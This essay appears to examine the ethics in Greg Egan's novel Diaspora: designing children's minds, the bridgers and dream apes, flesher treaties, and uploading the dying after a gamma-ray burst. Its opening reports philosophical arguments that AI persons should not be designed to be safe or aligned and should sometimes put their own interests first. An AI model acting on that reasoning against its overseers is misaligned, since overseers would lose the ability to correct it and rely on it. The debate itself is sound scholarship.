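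Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza tried to explain why in "Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom" (2020). One of their examples is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers gave it the desire to fly into the Sun and die there collecting data. As *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) explains, they think that if the mission is trivial enough, Sun Probe lacks self-respect and its makers were wrong to create it. The same paper gives a second possible objection, that the makers of willing servants give them no opportunity to reflect on and change their values.

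Schwitzgebel (2025) went further in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*. He argued that people should not generally design artificial persons who will never act against human interests or whose goals simply match human ones, because a person with self-respect will sometimes put their own interests first. In *New Paper in Draft* (2025), a blog post introducing the argument, he gave the example of Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who ends up in a junkyard, serenely remembering her years of service to a girl.

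A child who loves mathematics is better off than Klara or Sun Probe, since ve studies theorems for vis own pleasure and can stop. Yatima isn't particularly compliant. Ve argues with Inoshiro and eventually leaves Konishi for a polis with different interests, so the settings didn't keep ver in the Mines.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) considers the objection that an AI can't be autonomous if its training has inclined it towards certain values, and replies that this demands a freedom humans don't have either. That reply also supports parents who only encourage a taste. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) suggests a limit to parents' influence. On the Aristotelian view it examines, intelligent agents flourish by choosing their own projects and resisting arbitrary interference, so making them subordinate would damage their lives. By these arguments, parents could give a child a love of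 mathematics but not an inability to question it.

### The bridgers' chain

The bridgers want to repair a division among the fleshers. Some exuberants have changed only their digestion or their lungs, but thirty or forty surviving lines have altered language, perception or thought. Some of these understand genetics or ecology as easily as a static understands a rock. The groups divide the world into such different categories, and care about such different things, that even translation software can't always make them intelligible to one another.

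Liana explains the bridgers' solution in chapter 3. Their founders came to Atlanta from Turin three centuries earlier, and each generation has made small changes to its children's brains. The changes go in different directions, so the children differ from their parents and increasingly from each other. Two bridgers may barely understand one another, but a chain of other bridgers can always translate for them, and nobody currently needs a chain of more than four.

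Suppose people differ in a single trait, scored from 0 to 100, and anyone can understand people within 20 points. Someone at 0 can't talk directly to someone at 100, but they can communicate through four intermediaries, at 20, 40, 60 and 80. For any other pair, the number of intermediaries needed is the distance divided by 20, rounded up, minus one. If the bridgers spread out to cover 200 points, the two ends would need nine.

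Each conversation in the chain can also lose some of the meaning. With four intermediaries there are five conversations, and if each conveys 90 per cent of the meaning, only 59 per cent arrives. Some of the questions interpreters relay to Yatima and Inoshiro in Atlanta are very odd, such as whether anyone in Konishi eats music.

Real minds differ in many ways at once, which makes the programme much harder. Six people can span one trait if they sit at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on its scale. With the same steps, it takes 36 people to cover every combination of two traits, and 216 for three. A small community can't rely on chance to fill all those places.

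If a generation is thirty years, the bridgers have had about ten since Turin. A family that started at 50 and moved five points in the same direction each generation would have reached one end of the scale by now. Parents and children would understand each other easily, but a person at 50 would need an interpreter to talk to a great-great-great-grandchild at 75.

The bridgers can test changes such as disease resistance on what Orlando calls "offal trees", living assemblies of organs without a brain. They can't test changes to the mind this way, so they have a version of Konishi's problem with mind seeds, and the first person to experience a new change is presumably a child.

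### Making a child to be a link

Bridgers have children only by deliberate choice, because adults can't conceive until they take hormones from specially altered plants. Most bridgers are male or female, but some can have a child alone. The community has a purpose for each child's mind that is unrelated to what the child might have wanted.

Parents have had children partly for someone else's benefit before. In 2000 an American couple, Lisa and Jack Nash, had a son, Adam, after doctors selected an embryo whose umbilical cord blood could treat his sister's fatal blood disease. A common defence of such choices is that Kant forbade treating people *merely* as a means, and parents can need a child's help while also loving the child for its own sake. The bridgers could use the same defence, but they ask more of their children. Adam had no further use for his cord blood, whereas a bridger child will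 think with the altered brain for life.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) makes a stricter Kantian argument about digital persons. He thinks it is wrong to make a person to serve any purpose of ours, even the purpose of living freely, because we have no right to impose a purpose on someone's life. If this is right, Konishi wrongs every child it creates, whether the parents want a mathematician or just someone to love. Its citizens could never have children without doing wrong, which seems too strict when the purpose is the child's own good. Pruss's worry about control is more persuasive when the design mainly benefits other people.

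A child's benefits and burdens also depend on their place in the chain. If one person stood at every point on the scale, someone at 50 would understand forty others, while someone at 0 would understand only twenty. Savulescu's principle would therefore give parents a reason to aim for the middle, other things being equal. If they all did, nobody would be at the ends, and the bridgers would never reach the more distant exuberants. The programme therefore works only if some parents give their child a smaller circle of friends for the sake of people the child may never meet.

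A bridger in the middle may not be free to leave. If ve is at 40 and no one else is between 20 and 60, the community would split in two without ver. The bridgers could prevent this by having several people near each point.

Rupert Cocke, in his newsletter *Sharpen Your Axe*, uses the bridgers as a metaphor for people who keep political opponents talking. One of his examples is the Catalan Socialists, who accept parts of the nationalists' story but don't want a separate state, so both sides criticize them. They chose this position as adults, however, and could leave it by changing their opinions. A bridger can stop interpreting for others but still has a mind that makes some people easy to understand and others almost impossible.

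Bridgers can change this to some extent. Any of them can rewrite parts of their genome by injecting new DNA in a fatty capsule that targets particular cells, rather like the particles that carry today's mRNA vaccines. But many of the genes that shape a brain act before birth, so replacing them in an adult might not change its structure much. A bridger would also have to consider how moving from 40 to 80 would affect everyone else, and the community has an interest in ver leaving the parents' choice alone.

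After the disaster, Orlando lives as software, and he creates his son, Paolo, before the voyage. In Atlanta, Orlando had teased his visitors by kissing Liana to show what a body was good for, but Paolo treats a body as something to wear on special occasions. *Mammoth Books Presents Wang's Carpets* (2012), a reissue of the story that became part of the novel, opens with Paolo in a bath in "full traditional anatomy", which he found uncomfortable at first. He lets the warm water relax him gradually, though he could have relaxed at once "by decree".

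Paolo can therefore change his body and his mood far more easily than a bridger can. The scene of his death shows that he can discard a flesher's fear of dying, and he was free to feel differently about having a body than his father, Orlando, had hoped.

Paolo also makes choices for future versions of himself. Before the launch, he used a non-sapient model of his mind to predict whether he would enjoy exploring a lifeless planetary system, then agreed to wake if his ship found one. This is much closer to consent than anything a parent can obtain, because each copy starts with the values Paolo had when he agreed. Egan notes that the lizards in the courtyard were also copied, without being asked.

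### The dream apes

The dream apes' ancestors reduced the language centres of the brain to the level of the higher primates. Liana says the dream apes are still more intelligent than any other primate, but they have few tools and probably no longer understand where they came from. They also can't modify themselves, "even if they want to".

The New Atlantis says the dream apes chose to eliminate speech to be closer to nature. In Liana's account, only their ancestors made that choice. Those ancestors could consent for themselves, as adults can consent to a vow of silence, but the living dream apes inherited the result. Liana calls the ancestors' choice "a deliberate renunciation of possibilities", though she is hardly a neutral judge, since she is a bridger who has devoted her life to keeping people in contact.

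The American philosopher Joel Feinberg described what might be wrong with such a choice in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). A two-month-old baby can't use a right to walk down the street, but someone who cut off the baby's legs would violate it in advance. Feinberg thought adults should keep a child's important options open until the child can choose between them. He applied this to Amish parents, whom the US Supreme Court had allowed in 1972 to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A young adult who leaves an Amish community can still go back to school, but a dream ape who wanted language would have no way to get it.

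Every upbringing closes some options, so Feinberg's right to an open future can't require parents to keep them all open. A bridger child who finds one kind of exuberant easy to understand will find another kind harder. But the child can still talk about the problem, ask for help and perhaps change. Language is unusual among these options because people need it to learn about most of the others.

In "Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future" (1997), the bioethicist Dena Davis used Feinberg's argument to oppose the wish of some deaf couples to deliberately have a deaf child. Many deaf people disagree, pointing out that a deaf child can have a full language and a rich culture. The dream apes' ancestors couldn't give this answer, because they gave up human language without replacing it with anything comparable.

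Habermas's argument also applies most strongly to the dream apes. He thought children could come to terms with their upbringing by arguing about it with their parents. The dream apes can't argue, and even if they could, their parents couldn't explain the decision.

The best defence of the dream apes' ancestors is that their descendants may be happy, with close families and much less worry than people who can discuss the distant future. But the dream apes' lack of complaint is poor evidence of this, because to complain they would need some idea of what they have lost. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that the best judges of two ways of life are people who know both. The dream apes have never had language, and their ancestors had not yet lived without it when they chose to give it up.

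The later generations of dream apes had no real choice. Parents without language couldn't have restored it to their children, and a talking child in a family that couldn't talk would have been very lonely. The ancestors could have avoided this by changing themselves but not their eggs and sperm. Bridgers can do that, because their injections alter future children only when they target the cells that produce eggs or sperm.

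The dream apes can't understand an offer to restore their language well enough to accept or refuse it, so an outsider who wanted to restore it would face a difficulty similar to that of helping a mad citizen in Konishi. Giving language to only one child would cut it off from its family, so the outsider would probably have to change a whole group at once. That would be hard to justify as a rescue if the dream apes are healthy and content.

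The bridgers' plan leads to a similar problem. Orlando hopes they will eventually have people who can deal with every exuberant community on its own terms, which would connect all the fleshers on Earth. If that includes the dream apes, the last few bridgers in the chain would have to have less and less language, and the final one might be almost as unable to change as the dream apes. The bridgers could avoid this by ending the chain with someone who can still ask to be different, even if that leaves the dream apes out of reach.

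## Treaties, distance and distrust between citizens, fleshers and gleisners

The bridgers want every group of fleshers to be able to talk to every other, but fleshers and citizens hardly talk. A treaty about eight hundred years old bars the Coalition's drones and satellites from intruding on fleshers, and the flesher enclaves are inviolable. The two sides also keep their communication networks separate because both have committed abuses since the Introdus. A citizen of Konishi therefore can't look at Atlanta from above or call anyone there.

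### What the treaty protects

The treaty leaves most of the Earth open to citizens. In chapter 1, drones wander the planet's forests and oceans, and the orphan finds live lions through one of them. Citizens may watch any animal they like, as long as they leave the fleshers alone.

India similarly forbids anyone to go within five nautical miles of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose people have resisted almost all contact with outsiders. Officials still check on the islanders from a distance. After the tsunami of December 2004, they sent a helicopter to look for survivors, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at it. The Coalition has apparently given up even checks from a distance.

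Unlike the Sentinelese, who never negotiated their rule, fleshers presumably negotiated their treaty, but it's hard to see who could have signed for all of them. They have no common government, and some exuberants can't understand each other even with translation software. The dream apes couldn't understand the treaty even if someone read it to them. It probably gives them what they would want, but they have no way to ask for an exception.

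The treaty is also about eight centuries old. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that no generation has the right to bind the next, and he calculated from mortality tables that every law should lapse after 19 years. By that standard, the fleshers should have renewed the treaty about forty times. The bridgers' founders reached Atlanta only three centuries ago, so the treaty is five centuries older than the community it protects there. Some citizens have lived under it from the beginning. Hermann, who became software in the 21st century, could remember the Coalition agreeing to it, if ve has kept the memory through vis changes of personality.

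Jefferson's objection is weaker against a treaty that mainly requires people to keep out, because a flesher who wants visitors could invite them. But separate networks make it difficult to send the invitation.

### Inoshiro's argument

Inoshiro has found two abandoned gleisner bodies within walking distance of Atlanta. Ve and Yatima could operate them by remote control from Konishi, but Inoshiro argues that this would break the treaty because the robots would be a kind of drone. Inoshiro thinks the treaty doesn't prohibit the two citizens from moving into the robots and walking in as autonomous beings.

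To move into the robot, Yatima has to be copied. Vis exoself suspends ver in Konishi, and a copy, translated into the gleisners' version of the Shaper language, wakes in the robot with all vis memories. After the trip, the copy is supposed to return to the polis, which will then erase the suspended original. If something destroys the robot in the jungle, Konishi can restart the original, who will lack only the memory of the visit.

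Inoshiro has a point about remote control. A drone's operator can watch people without facing them or letting them know, and can send another drone if they destroy the first. Fleshers can see a citizen who walks up to them, ask ver what ve wants and tell ver to leave.

But Yatima and Inoshiro will also take home everything they see and hear, though later than a drone would send it. If the fleshers signed the treaty to keep their lives private, Inoshiro's method defeats that purpose almost as thoroughly as a drone would. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires governments to interpret a treaty in good faith and in light of its object and purpose. Inoshiro has picked the interpretation that lets ver go, and no flesher has had a chance to dispute it.

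The argument also deals only with the ban on drones. The enclaves are inviolable, and people can trespass on them too. At best, Inoshiro has shown that two citizens may walk up to the edge of Atlanta and ask to come in.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a stranger who arrives peacefully in another country has a right not to be treated as an enemy. This is only a right to visit, and the inhabitants may turn the stranger away if they can do so without causing his death. Kant thought China and Japan had been wise to restrict European visitors, given how Europeans had behaved elsewhere. By his standard, Yatima and Inoshiro do nothing wrong by arriving, but the bridgers may send them home, where both have a stored original.

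### Orlando's reception

When two robots come out of the jungle, it is natural to suspect that gleisners are on Earth, a thought that horrifies Orlando. He still welcomes the citizens inside the robots, and Liana explains the bridgers' work.

Gleisners have human-shaped bodies and live at his pace, which makes them possible rivals and may explain why he fears them more than citizens. Citizens need very little of the Earth's surface, and Konishi's hardware sits deep under Siberia. Gleisners could use the same land as fleshers, and they seem to have left the planet to them long ago to avoid conflict. Because Yatima and Inoshiro arrive in gleisner bodies, they look like gleisners returning to a planet they had agreed to leave.

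They might have reassured him by announcing themselves first, but the separate networks that protected fleshers from unwanted messages made this difficult.

Yatima and Inoshiro must live at Orlando's pace while they are with him. Every hour in Atlanta is about 33 days for friends in Konishi who carry on at full speed, and a full day is more than two years. A citizen who spends an afternoon talking to a flesher therefore misses several months of vis friends' lives.

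Over longer periods, the gap makes it hard to keep up a relationship. Ten years of Orlando's life are about eight millennia for a citizen at full speed. If Yatima promised to come back in ten years and didn't slow down in the meantime, vis values could drift a long way before then, so Orlando would have little reason to count on ver.

Renegotiating the treaty would be just as awkward. If the fleshers took a month to discuss a proposal, citizens at full speed would wait 67 subjective years for the answer. They could slow down or suspend themselves, as citizens often do for other reasons, but only if they cared enough about the fleshers to bother.

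### A person without a tag

Fleshers don't give off identity tags as citizens do, so when Yatima meets Orlando, ve must consciously override the sense that he is "not a real person."

The first chapter suggests how ve acquired this reaction. Early on, the orphan had no prejudice and linked the word "person" both to citizens' icons and to the features that fleshers and gleisners share in the library's pictures. Then, in the public square, it noticed that each citizen had a permanent tag, which the figures in the library lacked. Only figures with tags replied when it spoke to them. By the time Yatima meets Orlando, ve has spent years in a world where something that looks like a person but has no tag is usually a picture.

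Yatima has reasons to know better. Vis usual icon copies a tall flesher in a purple robe, whose words gave ver vis name. Ve has also been in Orlando's position. As an orphan, ve had no identity tag of vis own, and most of the citizens in the square took little notice of ver.

People with the Capgras delusion believe that someone close to them, such as their wife, has been replaced by an impostor who looks exactly the same. The psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed in 1990 that these patients still recognise the face but no longer have the emotional response that normally comes with it, and that they invent the impostor to explain its absence. Yatima also doesn't receive a signal that ve expects but, unlike the patients, ve works out what has gone wrong and trusts vis reasoning over the feeling.

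This is to vis credit, but it takes effort. A citizen who was tired, bored or in a hurry might not make the effort, and one who wanted something from the fleshers would have a motive not to. The treaty is useful because it applies whatever citizens feel. Someone who can't shake the impression that fleshers are pictures can still keep vis drones away from them.

Fleshers also lack the keys that citizens use to prove who they are. Orlando can tell Yatima yes or no in ordinary speech, but in a polis his agreement would have no more weight than a stranger's unsigned note unless someone vouched for it.

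The polises could easily supply the missing tag. In the asteroid scape, software tags a lump of rock with its mass, spin and chemical composition. A similar program in the gleisner bodies could tag every flesher Yatima meets. That might remove the false impression, but Yatima's respect for Orlando would then depend on software that someone could switch off.

The philosopher Richard Rorty thought people seldom learn to respect strangers from arguments about what makes someone a person. In "Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality" (1993), he put more trust in stories and familiarity, which let people see how much a stranger's life resembles their own. Yatima gains some of this familiarity during the visit, when Orlando jokes with ver and shows ver his home. Two decades later, ve and Inoshiro are the ones who go back to Atlanta when it is in danger.

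The bridgers have their own test for who belongs. Plants around their settlement move aside for people who give off the right pheromones, so a borrowed robot body would presumably fail.

### Protecting people who weren't asked

The gleisners keep their distance from fleshers but protect them. The asteroid they divert in chapter 1 is three hundred thousand years from a possible collision, about as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

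They act so early because it makes the work easier. Ignoring the complications of its orbit, shifting the asteroid by the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, over three hundred thousand years would mean changing its speed by only about 6 centimetres a day. With a century to go, they would need to change it by about 175 metres a day. When NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, the impact changed the asteroid's speed by about 230 metres a day.

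The gleisners couldn't have acted much earlier, though. Inoshiro explains that they have only now modelled the asteroid's approach well enough, because the equations are chaotic and tiny errors grow until a prediction is useless.

The fleshers have the most to lose but take no part in the scene. When Inoshiro jokes about the laser slipping and killing them, Blanca replies drily that there would be three hundred millennia to try again. Blanca is right that a mistake would be easy to correct, so this is a very safe favour to do for people without asking them.

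In "Dangers of Asteroid Deflection" (1994), Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro pointed out that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. They feared that the technology might be more dangerous than the asteroids. The gleisners have shown no wish to misuse this ability, but Orlando, who is already afraid of gleisners walking in the forest, could do nothing to stop them if they steered an asteroid at it.

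The citizens treat the operation as a show. They float in a loose sphere around the asteroid's path, waiting for the flash, and laugh and cheer when the orphan flies in front of the rock. Inoshiro is furious with the orphan for spoiling the view. Nobody in the crowd is in danger, and most people would enjoy watching a skilful rescue. Watching this one is probably the closest some of these citizens come to thinking about fleshers.

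### Bacteria with spaceships

The gleisners take physical space much more seriously than the citizens do. Kirkus Reviews describes them as a "tiny minority" who insist on dealing with the universe in real time, and Publishers Weekly says that hardware links their software directly to the physical world.

Speed probably helps to explain why citizens care less about physical space. A flesher who calls someone on the Moon waits less than three seconds for a reply, since a radio message takes about 1.3 seconds each way. To a citizen at full speed, who thinks 800 times faster, the same wait feels like 34 minutes. A caller on Earth waits between half an hour and an hour for a reply from a gleisner in the middle of the asteroid belt, which feels like two to five weeks to a citizen. The solar system is in effect 800 times wider for citizens, while anyone in the same polis is only an instant away.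 These delays could make citizens lose interest in outer space without despising it.

The gleisners plan voyages to other stars, and some citizens mock those who would colonise the galaxy as "bacteria with spaceships", who know no better and have no choice. Bacteria spread because the ones that spread leave more descendants. In their view, an intelligent being can ask whether more territory would do it any good, and people with unlimited virtual worlds have little use for territory.

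This is a fair objection to expanding for its own sake, but the gleisners could have other motives. They may want to see other stars, or to avoid having everyone in one solar system if something goes wrong. The citizens also rely on distance for safety when they scatter their backups. The citizens' insult assumes that the gleisners follow an instinct they never examined, but gleisners are software and could presumably change what they want, as citizens can.

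The gleisners eventually send 63 ships to the 21 nearest stars. Carter-Zimmerman, a polis of citizens, later launches a thousand copies of itself in all directions, nearly sixteen times as many. Its citizens want to learn and don't intend to settle the galaxy. Citizens had called the gleisners bacteria, but an observer who saw only the launches could think the description fit the citizens just as well.

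### Karpal changes sides

Karpal, the gleisner astronomer who works on the Moon, gives up his robot body and joins Carter-Zimmerman, where physics comes first. He hopes to understand physics more deeply than he could with a mind that still thinks of everything in terms of a body. His reason is awkward for other gleisners, who think a body keeps them in touch with the real universe.

Both sides would probably accept that his move was a free choice. He can talk to citizens beforehand and learn what the change involves. The move doesn't require destroying a living brain, and Yatima's trip shows that a mind can pass between a polis and a robot body in both directions. If he regretted the move, he could ask for another body.

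His choice still raises some difficulty about consent. In Carter-Zimmerman he may learn to think in ways that would make life in a robot seem cramped, and he can't fully know this in advance. But people who emigrate to study also come home changed, and few would deny that they consented to go.

Karpal's move also suggests that gleisners and citizens are divided more by opinion than by nature. They disagree about how fast to live and what to pay attention to, and either could adopt the other's way of life within a day. A flesher, however, can join a polis only by permanently giving up their body. No citizen in the novel becomes a flesher either, so Orlando and the citizens can't settle their differences by trying each other's lives.

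### What Jacobs finds missing

In The New Atlantis, the literary critic Alan Jacobs found the novel's reflections on sexuality, gender and embodiment interesting but "not to my mind very satisfying". He defines fleshers by their permanent bodies. Citizens can take on a body, but he notes that they seldom want to, and some are scathing about those who live in one.

Jacobs's main example is Paolo's brief return to a flesher's form before he dies. Jacobs thinks the body trembles because it loves repetition and is about to lose it. He compares Paolo with the Fox, a Greek tutor in C. S. Lewis's novel *Till We Have Faces*, who plans to poison himself and is ashamed that his body shakes. Unlike the Fox, who has to overrule his body, Paolo can leave his and never has to answer it.

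Jacobs's comparison also helps to explain Inoshiro's joke at the asteroid. Jacobs writes that bodies are vulnerable and know it. Inoshiro has backups and has never had a body that could be afraid for itself, so ve can find the fleshers' possible deaths exciting without being especially cruel.

The novel offers some evidence on the other side. The citizens in the square can look like anything, and the orphan sees figures of stained glass, smoke and hissing serpents, but all of them are shaped like upright apes. They smile and put a hand to the chest when they give their names. Nine centuries after the Introdus, they still use the human body to show that they are people, even though it no longer gets hungry or tired. Inoshiro, who has never needed skin, enjoys having a sense of touch in Atlanta. Carter-Zimmerman's citizens have kept solid bodies, so contempt for the flesh is a local custom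 rather than a necessary result of being software.

Jacobs has the stronger argument on gender. Egan makes the disappearance of gender more believable than the widespread disgust at anyone who takes a definite sex. That disgust is strange among people who can look like a worm or a column of smoke, and the novel does little to explain it. Perhaps citizens see Gabriel's maleness as a return to the biology their ancestors escaped. If so, their disgust comes partly from the same distaste for bodies that makes gleisners seem childish to them, and Gabriel has to live with it every day.

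### Who depends on whom

Citizens and gleisners are fairly close to equals. They sneer at each other, but either group could leave the other alone indefinitely, and anyone who dislikes one way of life can switch to the other.

Citizens and fleshers mostly avoid each other. Lit Hub calls Konishi's connection to humanity "tenuous", which fits its dealings with fleshers but implies that the citizens no longer count as human. Avoidance usually suits both sides. The bridgers, for example, run their own community, grow their own food and need no permission from a polis to change their children.

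The fleshers are still much the weaker side. If the Coalition broke the treaty, they would have no obvious way to punish it, and they might not even notice a well-hidden satellite. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. The fleshers are far better off than a slave, since nobody in a polis owns them or gives them orders. But their privacy lasts only as long as the citizens respect it, and so far the citizens have had little reason to violate it.

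The fleshers also depend on others for protection from space. They have no laser in the asteroid belt, and they don't want the gleisners, who do have one, on Earth. This arrangement works against a danger three hundred thousand years away, and no one has to speak to a flesher. But if a danger were only a few days away, the fleshers would have to act on the warning themselves, and they would first have to believe whoever brought it.

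## The Lacerta burst and uploading the dying

In 2996, Karpal, who is still a gleisner working on the Moon, finds that two neutron stars in the constellation Lacerta are about to collide and that the radiation will reach the Earth within four days. Yatima and Inoshiro return to Atlanta, twenty-one years after their first visit, to warn the fleshers, but many don't believe them. After the burst, the rescuers have to decide what they may do for dying people who turned down their help or can no longer answer.

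### Four days' warning

A neutron star is the collapsed core of a dead star, heavier than the Sun but only about 20 kilometres across. Two neutron stars orbiting each other lose energy as gravitational waves, so they slowly spiral together. In a circular orbit, the time left before they collide is proportional to the fourth power of the distance between them, so when the distance halves, only a sixteenth of the time remains. Two stars of typical mass with seven million years left would be about half a million kilometres apart, farther than the Moon is from the Earth. With four days left, they would be about 3,100 kilometres apart.

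Astronomers in the novel expected the pair, Lac G-1, to last another seven million years. Karpal studies irregularities in the orbit and realises that it is collapsing, which Kirkus Reviews notes contradicts all theory. He couldn't have had much more warning, because gravitational waves and gamma rays both travel at the speed of light. The stars collided years before he sees the orbit shrinking, so people can only prepare for the result.

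Real gamma-ray bursts could do serious damage from much farther away than nearby stars. In 2005 the physicist Brian Thomas and his colleagues modelled a ten-second burst about 6,500 light years from Earth. In their model, the gamma rays broke up nitrogen in the atmosphere, and the resulting chemicals destroyed about a third of the ozone layer, which took years to recover. The same burst ten times closer would deliver a hundred times as much radiation. The burst in the novel wrecks the atmosphere and causes a mass extinction, while the citizens and gleisners survive because their hardware can withstand cosmic radiation.

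A citizen running at full speed experiences four days as nearly nine years, so the polises had time to check Karpal's work and prepare a separate explanation for every kind of exuberant. But the fleshers had only four days to listen, and some of them could follow a speech only through the bridgers' chain of interpreters.

### Why many fleshers refuse

At a conference of fleshers in Atlanta, Yatima and Inoshiro urge people to move to the polises, or at least to take shelter. A static diplomat stirs up the suspicion that the citizens have invented the danger to trick or force everyone into a second Introdus. Some of the audience reject the advice outright, and others fail to see how urgent it is. Ellis describes the response as "derision and revulsion".

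The suspicion is false but not absurd. The fleshers cannot check Karpal's measurements themselves. They have heard for centuries that the stars are safe, and now two strangers in borrowed robots say everyone should give up their bodies by the end of the week.

Suppose a flesher thinks the collision could happen at any time in the next seven million years. The chance of it happening in a particular week is then about one in 365 million. If the flesher thinks the chance that the citizens would attempt such a trick that week is only one in ten million, a trick is still about 36 times as likely as a burst. This exaggerates the case for disbelief, because astronomers' theories turn out to be wrong much more often than once in millions of years, but it shows why a flesher could mistake an honest warning for a lie.

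Past abuses, which had led the two sides to separate their networks, made trust harder still. Something similar happened in Pakistan after 2011, when newspapers revealed that the CIA had used a fake vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found in "In Vaccines We Trust?" (2022) that vaccination rates then fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, compared with other districts. The vaccines that parents refused were real, but the parents had a good reason to be suspicious.

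The fleshers' distrust is a better reason to refuse uploading than to refuse shelter. Someone who expects to live another forty years has about 2,000 weeks left. Even if the chance of a burst is only one in a thousand, staying outside carries an expected loss of about two weeks, so it is worth spending a week in a shelter if that would save their life in a burst. The shelter wouldn't keep anyone alive for long after the biosphere collapsed, but people inside could wait for proof and then reconsider the citizens' offer. A very suspicious flesher might still object that a crowd in a basement would be an easy target for nanomachines.

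The dream apes, who have no language, couldn't weigh any of this. People could perhaps have led them into caves without explaining why, as they would move animals away from a fire, but couldn't have asked them whether they wanted to become software.

### Who the rescuers upload

Call to Reason describes a scene in which Yatima sits on a swing with a flesher child on vis lap. The sun comes out from behind clouds, which instinctively makes people hopeful, but this time the sunlight is deadly. Egan remarks that instincts rooted deep in genes and culture can be wrong.

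Liana dies in the disaster. Orlando is mortally wounded in the storm that follows the burst, according to Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)*, a reader's wiki. Yatima uses the Introdus machines on him. Over the next few years, citizens and gleisners search for other survivors, who are slowly suffocating, starving or dying of poison.

Accounts of the novel disagree about whether these people consented. Ellis writes that the mission fails except for "a few dying individuals who are incorporated without their permission", while other summaries say the rescuers offer to upload survivors. Both may be right about different people, since someone starving months after the burst can usually answer a question, but someone fatally injured in a storm may not be able to. Orlando's injuries make him a closer match for Ellis's description, but they don't show whether Yatima asked him or what he said.

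Orlando later joins Carter-Zimmerman's voyage and has a son, so he evidently finds reasons to go on living, but this doesn't prove he would have agreed to be uploaded at the time. In 1973 a propane explosion in Texas blinded Dax Cowart and burned most of his body. He begged his doctors to stop treating him, but they carried on for more than a year. He later became a lawyer and said he was happy to be alive, but until his death in 2019 he maintained that the doctors had been wrong to overrule him. Orlando could likewise be glad of his new life and still think Yatima should have let him die.

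### How uploading destroys the body

The Introdus machines are small enough to reach individual connections between brain cells. As they record the brain, they chemically turn it into a crystal that computes what the brain would have computed, so the original can't survive.

Scientists who map brains today also destroy the tissue, for the simpler reason that an electron microscope can't see inside a solid sample. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which surgeons had removed from a woman with epilepsy. The researchers cut the sample into more than 5,000 slices and found about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, and even a complete map of its wiring would leave out much of the information needed to make a copy think.

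For a dying person, a scan that copied the brain without harming it would make the moral problem worse. Orlando would still be lying wounded in the storm while a second Orlando woke up in a polis, and it would be hard to say that Yatima had saved the wounded one.

### Does Orlando survive?

The philosopher David Chalmers discussed this difficulty in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). If a copy made without harming the original is a different person, it is unclear why destroying the original would make the copy the same person. This suggests destructive uploading is a form of death.

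Chalmers also gave an argument that a person could survive uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. He goes on talking and working as before, and it is hard to believe that any one operation kills him. After a hundred months he has no biological brain left, but he still seems to be the same man. If he can survive this, he can perhaps also survive having his whole brain replaced in a hundred minutes.

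The Introdus machines rebuild a brain in place, which makes them more like Chalmers's surgeons than like a scanner that builds a copy somewhere else. The resemblance is closest if the brain keeps working throughout. In chapter 1, Egan describes the figure in the library image as calm while the machines take it apart. This suggests that the process doesn't hurt, but not that the person stays awake.

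Parfit thought people worry too much about whether the later person is strictly the same as the earlier one. He believed what matters is that someone in the future has the right connections to a person's memories, intentions and character. Orlando's connections seem strong, because a skill he learnt in a biological body has survived the change. On the voyage he uses his training as a bridger to make the first two-way contact with an alien intelligence.

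Eric Olson took the opposite view in *The Human Animal* (1997), published the same year as *Diaspora*. He argued that each of us is a living organism, and an organism can't continue as a program. On this view, Orlando dies in Atlanta, and the citizen who remembers kissing Liana never met her. A perfect replica would also have Orlando's skills, so the citizen's success with the aliens doesn't refute Olson.

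Yatima doesn't have to settle this dispute before helping Orlando, who is dying. If Parfit is right, uploading gives Orlando nearly everything he could want from survival. If Olson is right, it ends his life slightly early and creates someone new who believes he is Orlando. That new person will grieve for Liana, which is bad, but the original loses very little. A healthy flesher at the conference would risk much more by uploading. If Olson is right, anyone who uploads before the burst dies because of a prediction. This uncertainty is therefore a good reason to wait before the burst, but only a weak reason to refuse uploading afterwards.

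Some people would refuse to be uploaded even if they were sure of surviving. In a hostile review, Brothers Judd says the novel's characters aren't human and treats mortality as the fundamental tension of human life. A flesher who believed this could accept all of Parfit's reasoning and still prefer to die as a human.

### Mill's bridge

Mill's example of the man on the unsafe bridge seems at first to justify uploading fleshers who refuse. The fleshers at the conference don't want to die of radiation, just as the man doesn't want to fall into the river, and they refuse because they think there won't be any radiation.

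But Mill's permission covers only a bridge already known to be unsafe. Where there is only a *danger* of harm, he thought others should warn an adult and then let him decide, unless he was delirious or too agitated or absorbed to think. The fleshers have been warned. Karpal may be certain of his result, but the people he wants to save have no independent reason to share his certainty.

Grabbing someone's arm also delays him by only a few seconds, and if the bridge is sound, he can cross it later. A flesher who is uploaded loses their body permanently. At most, Mill's argument would justify the citizens in pushing people into shelters before the burst, and even that much force would convince many others that the diplomat was right.

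Courts have dealt with patients who refuse treatment because they don't accept the facts. In 1978 doctors in Tennessee wanted to amputate the feet of Mary Northern, a 72-year-old woman with gangrene. She said her feet were only dirty and would get better. The judges ruled that she couldn't make the decision because she didn't grasp her condition. They said they would have honoured a refusal from someone who understood it and still preferred to keep her feet.

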